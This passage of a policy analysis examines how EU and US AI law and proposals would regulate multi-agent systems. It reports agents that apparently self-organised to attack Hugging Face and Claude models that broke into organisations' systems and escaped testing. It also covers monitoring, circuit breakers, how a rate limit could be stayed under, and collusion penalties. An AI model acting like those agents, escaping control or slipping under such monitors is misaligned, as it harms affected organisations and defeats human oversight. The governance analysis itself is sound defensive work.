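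The size of the AI system behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face varies widely with the definition used. The system contained tens of thousands of agents if it includes every agent OpenAI was running, 1,200 or so if it includes only those that communicated through the message board, and 700 or so if it includes only those that shared the goal of the attack and joined it. If a system must have an orchestrator, there was no system, because the agents organised themselves.

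Requiring all five tests would cover only the user's script, which is probably the least worrying case in the table, while requiring any one of them would cover almost every case. A more promising rule would treat agents as one system when one party directs them and their results feed into a common product. This rule would count the 10,000 conversations as separate systems, the script as one system, and the hired translator as part of the system for that one task. It would still miss the open market and groups that form by themselves, and it would need a minimum size to exempt the script's author.

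### How the AI Act separates models from systems

The EU's AI Act contains no test for where one AI system ends and another begins. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments (quoted in Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). The definition does not limit the number of models, so ten models working together can be one system. In practice the boundary tends to follow the product, because a provider offers or uses a system for an intended purpose, and the provider's duties depend largely on that purpose. *Regulating AI Agents*, the 2026 paper, argues that the Act assumes people can draw stable boundaries around a system when it enters use, an assumption that holds less well for agents.

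EU law sets separate duties for general-purpose models. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects, the model and the system. The model's provider is responsible for the model, and the agent's provider is responsible for the system. The deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system, has its own duties. These three roles may belong to one company or to three.

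By the same reasoning, the routed product involves four regulated objects: three models and one system. Ten thousand copies of a model are still one model, and they form one system if the company offers them as a single service. When one firm's agent hires another's, there are two systems with two providers, and this scheme doesn't clearly make either provider responsible for what the two systems do together. An open market contains many systems, but the market as a whole may have no provider.

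The user's script is harder to classify. Osmond and Jego argue that the division between provider and deployer breaks down when someone takes an open model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. Under Nannini and colleagues' reading, the person who builds the agent can be both provider and deployer of a new system, which partly answers the objection. But the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from a deployer's duties, and most of a provider's duties apply only to high-risk systems.

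Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, whatever its internal design. The inventory gives a practical boundary for a team with fixed tools. But an agent that can bring in other agents during a task can add connected systems after its provider has finished the inventory.

Enforcement is also split between national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents complicate this division of work. The Commission has proposed giving the AI Office central oversight of systems built on general-purpose models. One regulator would then be more likely to see both a composite system and the models inside it.

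### High-risk composites and composites outside both sets of rules

A system is high-risk if certain EU product-safety laws cover it or the product in which it is a safety component, or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education or the administration of justice. This classification does not depend on the compute used to train the system's models.

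Two composite systems, each made of ten models trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, can have different duties under the EU's AI Act. Nannini and colleagues classify a system that ranks job applicants as high-risk. A system that writes and deploys software normally has only transparency duties under the Act, plus duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into certain products. A team of accounting agents can process invoices without becoming high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness.

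The provider of the hiring system must manage its risks continuously and design it to be accurate, robust and secure. Article 15 also requires resilience against errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. A regulator could apply this requirement to mistakes that pass from one agent to another. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. This may be a serious obstacle for a team of agents whose members change during use. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

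Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials also indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A swarm sold for any kind of office work would therefore probably be high-risk unless its provider excluded those uses explicitly and consistently.

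If a customer changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the customer becomes its provider. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly in advance that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

The systemic-risk rules do not cover a composite if every model in it is below 10^25 FLOP and the Commission has designated none of them. The high-risk rules do not cover it if it has no high-risk purpose and, for a general-purpose system, the provider has properly excluded such purposes. A team of agents that searches software for security flaws could meet all these conditions. Neither set of rules would then require anyone to assess whether the team could carry out a serious cyberattack, although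 the Act's prohibitions and any relevant transparency rules would still apply to the team, and the models' providers would keep their basic duties.

The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess models with systemic risk for four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but following it gives a developer a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. It calls for testing models inside larger systems with tools, and it lists collusion with other AI systems as a source of risk. These provisions are the best suited to composite systems, but they apply only when a component exceeds the training-compute threshold or the Commission has designated it as a model with systemic risk.

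### Whether the Commission could designate a combination

To designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission has to compare it with the most advanced models, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by that comparison. Whether this power could apply to a group of models depends on where the group's capabilities come from.

Kimi K2.5 is probably below the threshold, but it would be a plausible candidate for designation because the skill of directing sub-agents is in its own parameters. If the Commission designated it, the resulting tests could cover its agent swarm without anyone having to define where the swarm ends.

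MAKER is a poor candidate for designation because its ability came from the procedure. Its model, gpt-4.1-mini, is not comparable on its own to the most advanced models, and a user could replace it with another of similar accuracy. Designating the model would also put the duties on OpenAI, which did not build MAKER.

If ten different models matched a frontier model only when working together, the Commission would have to show that one of them met the criteria individually or argue that the combination is itself a model. The second argument would be more plausible if a company sold the ten through a single programming interface, because customers could build on the combination as they would on one model. Even so, the argument would probably fail, because the Act treats models and systems separately and the Commission regards agents as systems. In an open market, the combination might also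 change before the Commission reached a decision.

### The research exemption

A company may run very large groups of agents before it releases the model behind them, as OpenAI did in July 2026. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a provider places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. A separate exemption covers models and systems built and used solely for scientific research. These exclusions are meant to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research, according to Recital 25 (reprinted at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

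In the same summer as the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He considers it a stretch to treat an escape from a test as putting an agent into service. The European Commission also describes research, development and prototyping before release as outside the Act.

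An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official counted the attack on Hugging Face as such a case, and it did affect customers in the EU. But the testing exemption depends on whether the provider has released the model or put it to use, and an accidental escape is hard to describe as either.

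Internal use provides a stronger argument for applying the Act. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the Union. If staff in Europe already used a model for their work, the provider might no longer be able to say that it was only testing before deployment. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that the Act may cover models that companies never release, such as the internal prototype involved in the July attack. Whether the argument works against OpenAI depends on how and where its staff used that model.

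The scientific exemption may not help developers much either. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which relaxes some rules for research under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year. On this reading, a small model built to study deception would qualify, but work to improve a commercial model would not. Pistillo acknowledges that size is an uncertain guide, since some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

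Another argument relies on duties that begin before release. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and the Code of Practice extends this duty to the model's whole life, including development. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's inquiries told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is easier to make for a model that the provider later sells than for a prototype it never releases.

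The Act's provisions on testing in real-world conditions offer less support. Such testing falls outside the exemption, but *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes it as a temporary trial with human participants and prior official approval. This description hardly fits agents that unexpectedly broke into other organisations' computers.

Soon after the incidents, the Commission began talking to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Foo reported on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 2 August, it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described the first known use of that power in early September, when the Commission had asked unnamed developers for information about security, safety and copyright.

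The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the panel that the information requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot escape. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of the inquiries. Bot Mutiny reports that the AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient.

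As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing them and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing both companies' replies. An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex sets out how the Commission opens and closes proceedings that may lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the Act should change to cover the testing phase.

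The models in these incidents are very probably above the European threshold. A company testing a group of sub-threshold models would have a stronger defence, because no duty to assess systemic risk applies to those models at any stage unless they are designated. The Commission would have to rely on the rules for AI systems, which generally begin to apply when a provider releases a system or puts it into service. If the agents formed a group by themselves during a test, as OpenAI's did, the company could argue that it had never released that group or put it into service.

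## Proposals to regulate the assembled system or its developer

When one company builds a composite system and uses or sells the system's output, lawmakers know whom to regulate, but they must still decide what triggers the company's legal duties. The trigger could be the system's total compute, its performance in tests, the size of the company, or whether the system has any trait on a list of banned traits.

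An invented firm makes the proposals easier to compare. It has twelve employees, trains no models and sells searches for security flaws in its clients' software. It has downloaded an open model like Kimi K2.5, which took an estimated 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The model is therefore probably below the threshold in the EU's AI Act and almost certainly below the American ones. An orchestrator directs 300 agents, all running on that model. The firm completes one job an hour, and each job takes about 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP of inference compute, the earlier estimate for a large Kimi swarm task. Over a year that comes to

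8,760 × 6.7 × 10^18 ≈ 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP

If the firm rents 16 data-centre chips at $2.50 an hour each, it pays about $350,000 a year. A large AI developer might run the same 300 agents in its own offices, and some proposals would treat the two companies very differently.

### Triggers on aggregate compute

One US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, comes close to setting a training-compute threshold for a whole system. It would bar anyone from deploying an "advanced artificial intelligence system" without complying with a government testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. According to Congress Docket, the bill defines such a system as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, although the Secretary of Energy could, with Congress's approval, replace that definition.

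Unlike California's law, which counts the operations used to train a model, this bill counts the operations used to train a system. If a system contained sixty different models, each trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a prosecutor could argue that it exceeds the bill's threshold because the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The system's owner could answer that only the models were trained, not the system.

Adding up training compute makes no difference to the invented firm, because all its agents run on one model. But it could subject ordinary cloud services to regulation. A hosting company that offers a choice of 100 small models, each trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, has a total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold, even if the models never interact. To exempt it, the law would have to count only models that work together, which would require a test for which models belong to the same system.

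A trigger on inference compute could also cover cloud services that use a small model for a simple task at high volume. Suppose an email provider uses a model with 8 billion parameters to screen four billion messages a day for spam, at 500 tokens each. It would use about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year, roughly 200 times as much as the firm with 300 agents. A trigger low enough to cover the firm would also cover anyone who screened 20 million messages a day with the same model.

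Adding inference compute to training compute would not help either. Each year the firm uses only 1% as much compute for inference as was used to train its model, so doubling the total would take a century.

President Biden's rescinded executive order instead required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Heim and Koessler point out that a company can use such a cluster to run models as well as to train them, so the rule would have given the government some information about where very large groups of agents could run. It would not have revealed smaller groups. The firm's average over the year is about 1.9 × 10^15 operations per second, less than a fifty-thousandth of the reporting threshold.

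A more selective version would count the inference compute of a single job. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations wrote about 130 billion tokens. Generating that many tokens on a model with Kimi's 32 billion active parameters would take at least 8 × 10^21 FLOP, more than a thousand times as much as one of the firm's jobs. A legislature could set a threshold between the two. This would cover enormous research projects, which few companies other than large developers can afford, and exempt the small firm. It would also exempt spam filters, since screening one message takes very little compute.

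Enforcement would be difficult. A cloud company can measure how heavily its chips are used, but it can't easily tell whether they are running one large job or many small ones. The customer knows, but could split a large job into several smaller ones. To check what the customer reports, an inspector would need records of which agents had used each other's results, and every operator of agents, including the harmless ones, would have to keep them.

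### Testing the assembled system

A regulator could ignore compute and require the builder of a system to test what it can do. In a small step toward this approach, the research lab Answer.AI recommended replacing "covered model" with "covered system" in California's SB 1047, which was later vetoed, in its post *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* (2024). According to Koessler and colleagues, sixteen companies accepted similar wording at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where they promised to set thresholds for severe risks from "a model or system".

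For the invented firm, this would mean testing the 300 agents together, with their orchestrator and tools. The firm would bear the cost, since only it has the complete system. Shen and Srinivasan found that teams of Claude agents behaved differently from single agents running on the same model, and testing the whole system addresses this problem.

Nobody can test every system that someone might assemble. Suppose a builder can fill five roles from a choice of 20 models, give the group any selection of 15 tools and connect the agents in one of four ways. The number of possible systems is

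20^5 × 2^15 × 4 ≈ 4.2 × 10^11

If each test took an hour and a million tests ran at once, testing would take about 48 years. This estimate leaves out the prompts and the number of agents, both of which can change the result.

The owner of a finished product has much less to test, because it has already chosen the models, their roles and the connections between them. A regulator could require the owner to test the product as customers receive it, and to test it again after changing a model, adding a powerful tool or raising the maximum number of agents. The regulator could also limit the tests to a few dangerous abilities. A company that sells a swarm of agents for office work would then have to test whether the swarm can break into a computer network, but not how well it writes reports.

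The choice of tools still leaves many combinations to test. Agents with too many tools may choose badly among them, so turning on every tool at once may not reveal the most a system can do. Software engineers often handle large numbers of combinations by testing every pair of settings instead. With 15 tools that can each be on or off, seven well-chosen tests include all four combinations of any two tools, while testing the full set would take 32,768. However, the seven tests may miss an ability that requires three particular tools together, such as tools for reading confidential files, running code and sending email.

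A failed attack in testing is also weak evidence of safety when the system can try many times. If a swarm fails in all 100 test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 3% per run, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a criminal who ran it another 100 times would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Testers therefore have to consider how many attempts an attacker can make, which may be very many with a small open model.

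A system's performance also depends on where it is deployed. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and the first attempt lost money. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, performance in Anthropic's offices improved substantially in a second experiment, with better models, better oversight tools and another AI agent acting as chief executive. The company then installed the same system at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Moving the system to an office with different people was enough to make the earlier results misleading. Anthropic has not published the training compute of these models, which probably exceeds the EU threshold, but there is no obvious reason why weaker models would be less sensitive to such a change.

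Such tests would be expensive for a small firm. Lyu and colleagues paid about $18 per task when OpenAI's Codex used sub-agents. At that price, running 50 tasks 100 times each would cost about $92,000, more than a quarter of the invented firm's yearly chip bill. An open model might be cheaper, but paying people to read the transcripts would add to the cost.

A law based on tests needs a way to decide who must test, because a system has no results until someone tests it. The number of agents is a poor guide, since a program can run agents one after another and get the same result more slowly. The tools the agents can use may be a better guide. For instance, a regulator could require tests from anyone who sells agents that can run code on other people's computers. This would cover the firm and exempt the spam filter, but would also cover many ordinary programming products.

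### What the European code asks about interacting models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already asks signatories to consider what a model could do with access to other models as tools. Its list of risk sources also includes collusion, conflict and miscoordination with other AI systems. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code demands extensive measures against malicious misuse of agents, while the AI Act itself gives such misuse relatively little attention.

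These provisions treat the other models in a system as part of the environment of the model being tested. This makes little difference when the system is a group of copies, because a developer that tests its model as a swarm of 300 is also testing the group. But in a system of different models, each developer can test only how its own model behaves with the partners it chooses, and a customer may later combine that model with partners that no developer tried.

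The information needed for a good test is also divided among companies. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gap between what a model's provider knows and what the companies that build and use agents know. For example, the provider may know that the model tends to defer to its peers, while the builder knows how many peers it will have. California's SB 53 has a similar division. Its definition of "deploy", as reprinted by Counsel Stack, includes making a frontier model available for "combination with other software". The legislators therefore expected such combinations but left the duties with the model's developer.

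The code would not help with the firm's 300 agents, because their model probably falls outside the code's systemic-risk provisions and the firm didn't train it.

### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose placing duties on large AI companies, partly because of the risks from groups of small models. They argue that the law should not assume hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model "just because the mini models were trained with less compute". They also imagine the danger of combining a capable autonomous agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons with a much weaker model that has some of that knowledge.

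Their sample statute would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The amount is illustrative. They suggest that lawmakers could count spending on compute instead, or combine the two measures. In 2025 they estimated that between five and ten American companies were at the frontier.

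Once a company is covered, the duties extend to everything risky that it does with AI, including work that no customer sees. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, which could range from publishing information to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face. In one of their examples, the company would have to disclose at regular intervals any major new capability in the models or systems it trains, stores or deploys. It would also have to disclose any major decision made between those reports that was likely to bring a large gain in capability. Nobody would have to decide where one system ends and the next begins, because a new capability would count whether it came from a new model, a better orchestrator or more agents.

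Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. With financial products, they supervise the bank, since a safe product can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside it. Composite systems are closer to financial products because their owners can change the component models and instructions every day.

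The proposal would close the gap in SB 53 that lets a large developer leave agents out of its safety framework if they run on a smaller model.

The twelve-person firm would have no duties. Its $350,000 bill for chips is far below $1 billion, and the sample statute would not count even that sum, because it covers only work intended to develop or train advanced models and the firm uses a model that somebody else trained. The same wording might exempt a very large company that spent $2 billion a year running agents on open models without training any models.

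Counting all spending on compute would cover that company without affecting most ordinary services. If the email provider rents its chips at the same price as the firm and runs them at 40% of their peak speed, its spam filter costs about $20 million a year. That is well below $1 billion, although the filter's inference compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A high spending limit is therefore less likely than an inference threshold of 10^25 FLOP to cover large services that run small models.

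Companies might try to stay under the limit by dividing their spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this trick. Banking regulators, for example, look at who controls a group of companies. They add that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier firms. That answer is persuasive for the largest developers, but it would not work for a lower limit meant to cover hundreds of small firms, because regulators would not know them all.

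Ball and Ramakrishnan see the exemption for small firms as an advantage because it spares start-ups and lets officials focus on a few companies. But they accept that models well behind the frontier may one day help many people build weapons, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" to that problem. Separate rules might work if only a few firms made the dangerous systems. Otherwise, governments might have to restrict the use and possession of powerful models, with serious risks to personal liberty, and invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

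They also describe a compromise in which the law would cover all the risky activities of any developer that had trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP. California could move SB 53 in this direction by extending the safety framework from a company's frontier models to its other AI systems.

Another way to regulate companies would be a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. Lawfare reports that officials in the US executive branch are considering one for AI. Its rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers. Critics fear that such a body would be captured by the industry or would stifle its members. It might write rules for assembled systems more quickly than Congress, but a firm that assembles such a system without training a frontier model would presumably not belong to it.

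### Banning systems by their abilities

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, would apply regardless of compute or company size. Their one-page summary defines artificial superintelligence as either an AI system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognition across a broad range of tasks, or AI systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

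Neither definition limits a system to one model. A group of agents working under one orchestrator is a system in the ordinary sense, so the ban appears to cover combinations. The phrase about easy modification could extend the ban to the individual model. If a developer's model became superintelligent as soon as someone connected 300 copies of it, a prosecutor might argue that the model itself was already illegal. The developer's legal duty would then depend on what other people could assemble from the model.

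According to its summary, the bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities, while Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story, describes it as covering a system that exceeds them. A patchwork AGI, the network of agents that can together do any task humans routinely perform, would meet the first description but not necessarily the second.

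The bill also bans systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it describes as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers is another. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. According to Common Dreams, the bill would also prohibit programs that can subvert shutdown commands.

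This list could easily cover the invented firm, because software that finds security flaws may also be able to exploit them. If a single agent could exploit them, nobody would have to settle whether the 300 agents form one system. The group would matter only if the agents together had a listed trait that none has alone, such as the ability to automate AI research. The firm might then not discover that its product was illegal until it had built and tested it, and testers would face the same enormous number of combinations as before.

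*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The bill's sponsors said in September that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build better AI, both of which are on the list. The objection applies to small models as well, because deceiving a person takes little ability and a broad reading of that trait could cover many models far below every compute threshold. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a court would have to determine the limit from the bill's text.

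This uncertainty matters because individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the bill applies to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys a banned system, and it covers reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An owner who kept adding agents to a swarm without testing it might count as reckless. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call reports that companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before development and get its approval before releasing a system to the public.

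When the sponsors introduced the bill, Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority for the next Congress. That narrower version would cover a group of sub-threshold models only if the group could do AI research. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, drafted by the non-profit ControlAI, against "artificial superintelligence systems". Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

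### Keeping the threshold as a first filter

Defenders of model thresholds can accept much of this criticism, because they never meant thresholds to be the only means of regulation. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives much the same practical reasons for using training compute as Heim and Koessler do. Heim and Koessler add that most requirements in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on training compute. If a group of small models is dangerous because of how someone uses it, other laws can deal with that use.

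Some of those laws already exist. If the firm's agents break into a computer, computer crime laws apply regardless of how many agents took part or how they were trained. A client that suffers damage may be able to sue for negligence. These laws mostly take effect only after the harm is done, which may be acceptable for a leaked customer list but not for an attack on a power grid.

Lawmakers could regulate particular uses of AI before any harm occurs, but such rules can be burdensome too. House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered in 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to services such as banking or to opportunities such as jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its wording was broad enough to cover a business that merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.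 Such a law would probably not have covered the firm with 300 agents, because finding software flaws does not decide who gets a loan or a job.

Compute thresholds may also be becoming a weaker filter. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) attributes the appeal of compute-based rules to a period when developers improved models mainly by enlarging the first training run. Progress was therefore fairly predictable and concentrated in a few companies, which governments could track through their use of chips and energy. Composite systems offer regulators none of these advantages, since a small company can improve one just by rewriting the orchestrator.

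Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning and reinforcement learning out of the compute count, which would exclude the training that teaches a model to direct sub-agents. They argued in 2024 that this was justified partly because such training usually used only about 1% as much compute as the first training run, and at most about 14% among large models. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited estimates of 10 to 20% of total training compute, and many observers expected the share to grow. The laws in the EU, California and New York count this later training, which seems the better choice if developers will train models to work together.

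The thresholds are still worth keeping, because they are easy to apply and find some dangerous models even if they miss other systems. Each of the proposals could operate alongside them. The case for the thresholds is weaker where legislators adopt them but never write the rules that are supposed to complement them. The AI Act has rules for high-risk systems, although a team of agents that looks for software flaws may fall outside those rules. SB 53 has no separate rules for systems.

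### The same 300 agents under each rule

The table shows how the rules apply to three companies: the twelve-person firm, a large developer that runs the same agents on the same model, and the email provider with its spam filter. It assumes the large developer spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and it covers only duties concerning the AI system described.

| Rule | Small firm, 300 agents | Large developer, 300 agents | Email provider, one small model |
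|---|---|---|---|
| Current model thresholds | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Summed training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Yearly inference compute above 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Tests for agents that can run code on other people's computers | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Company spending above $1 billion on AI development | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
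| Ban on listed traits | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |

The compute totals work worst, because a limit of 10^25 FLOP covers only the spam filter and exempts both groups of agents. Regulating large companies works well for the developer, which has the staff to meet the duties and is easy for officials to find. It would be a sensible first step, since the largest known incident, the attack on Hugging Face, involved agents that a large developer was running.

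Only mandatory tests and the ban on traits would affect the small firm. The ban could end its business whether or not its agents were dangerous. Tests would be more proportionate, especially if a regulator provided a standard set and paid part of the cost. But the firm could run its downloaded model on its own machines, and a regulator might not know the firm existed. A testing rule would therefore mainly affect firms that advertise their products or need insurance, and would do little to stop a criminal from assembling the same 300 agents in private.

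## Proposals for networks of agents with no single owner

A regulator can order a company to test a team of agents only if one company runs the team. In an open market, agents that belong to different people hire one another for short jobs, so no owner can test the whole group. Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, would therefore regulate the market itself. They describe four layers of defence: the market's design, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They don't expect any one layer to be enough, but hope the layers will fail for different reasons.

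In a hypothetical accident, a shop's agent investigates why the shop's payment software keeps crashing. It hires a second owner's agent, which traces the fault to orders of a certain length. A third owner's agent writes a short program that reproduces the crash. A fourth owner's agent, hired to find out how common the fault is, runs the program against 3,000 other shops. Their tills stop working for an afternoon, though nobody asked for an attack. The damage comes to $200 a shop, or $600,000 in total. Each agent runs on a different model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and even their combined training compute, 8 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

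### Rules built into the market

Tomašev and colleagues propose separating the market from the open internet. Agents would reach the outside world only through monitored gateways, and a person would approve actions with real consequences, such as payments or running code on other computers. In the invented case, a gateway would have held up the fourth agent until somebody approved its 3,000 connections. But a market is valuable because its agents can affect the outside world, so every gateway trades some of that value for safety. Tomašev and colleagues also concede that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve their requests.

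Each agent would have a cryptographic identity, a digital key that others cannot forge, and a central directory would link that identity to a verified legal owner. An agent created by another agent would inherit the link. A tamper-resistant log would record what each agent did. After the accident, the shops could quickly find the names of all four owners and see who had passed the program to whom, but not who was at fault.

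The market would also have circuit breakers, modelled on the rules that pause trading on stock exchanges. One could trip when transactions between agents rise suddenly, many new tools appear at once, or a group takes an unusual share of resources. The response could range from slowing one agent to pausing all non-essential activity.

Suppose the market halts any agent that contacts more than 500 outside computers in a minute. If the fourth agent tries to contact all 3,000 shops at once, it will be halted before it reaches about 2,500 of them. At 400 a minute, it will reach them all in seven and a half minutes without being halted.

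Tomašev and colleagues suggest quotas, taxes and extra inspections to limit concentrated computing power. They worry that a successful group of agents could spend its earnings on more computing power, outcompete everyone else and then resist attempts to control it. The limits concern inference compute, since the agents' models are already trained. The four agents in the invented case use too little compute for any of this to matter.

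A limit on each owner would not restrain a large group either. If no owner may use more than 5% of the market's capacity, thirty owners with 1% each all comply, even if their agents work as one group that uses 30%. To limit the group, the operator must first discover that it exists.

### Standards for agents and monitoring for groups

Under the second layer, each agent would need certified resistance to manipulation, its own restricted environment and a reliable way for overseers to stop it. Overseers would also have to be able to stop any work the agent had delegated, because halting the fourth agent achieves little if it has already given half its list to others. A good standard would also require agents to refuse to run unknown code on computers without permission. But the fourth agent might have met that standard and still run the third agent's program if the third had labelled it a compatibility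 check.

The third layer includes human overseers, tools for reconstructing accidents, and a search for abilities that agents have as a group. Since nobody can test every possible group, Tomašev and colleagues would first map which agents interact and identify tightly connected clusters, especially those whose resources and problem-solving ability rise together. Overseers would then need to test only those clusters.

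Researchers have tried the mapping step in simulations. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a population in which messages, exchanged objects, transfers of energy and family ties strengthen the connection between two agents. An algorithm then divides the population into communities. Because the map adds up contacts over the whole simulation, a community can include agents that never existed at the same time. This makes the map more useful for studying a society's history than for deciding which agents to halt now.

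*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) reports that test environments for groups of agents already log such maps and measure which agents have the most influence, but in those environments the operator can see every message. The method also suits lasting groups better than brief ones. Our four agents would stand out on a map of a busy market if they had completed 500 jobs together, but they worked together only once and would barely show up.

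Overseers also need to know what counts as unusual. Factories use control charts, which raise an alarm when a measurement moves too far from a fixed baseline. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) argues that fixed baselines are useless for groups of agents, whose behaviour drifts as they interact, and develops charts that adapt to the drift. However, overseers may miss a slow increase in ability if the baseline adapts to it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the long-term trend in what groups can do as well as watching for sudden jumps.

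The fourth layer, external regulation, covers liability, insurance, safety standards and international agreements. An insurer might have charged the fourth owner more because its agent could run code on other people's computers, or refused to cover it without better controls. But the insurer might not have foreseen what the agent would do with the third agent's program.

### An experiment with fines

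In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) build on the four-layer framework. They argue that overseers cannot rely on an agent's values, so a market should make misconduct unprofitable. Their main tool is a governance graph, a public list of the standings an agent can have and the rules for moving between them. An agent that breaks a rule might go from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and could later earn back its active standing. A program called the Oracle looks for violations in public records, and another called the Controller applies the penalties.

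For a penalty to deter collusion, it must satisfy

p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding in one round. If colluding adds $100 and the chance of a penalty is 25%, the expected loss must be at least $400. An owner who can abandon a fined agent and register a new one under a false name may lose only a deposit, so the fines depend on reliable identities.

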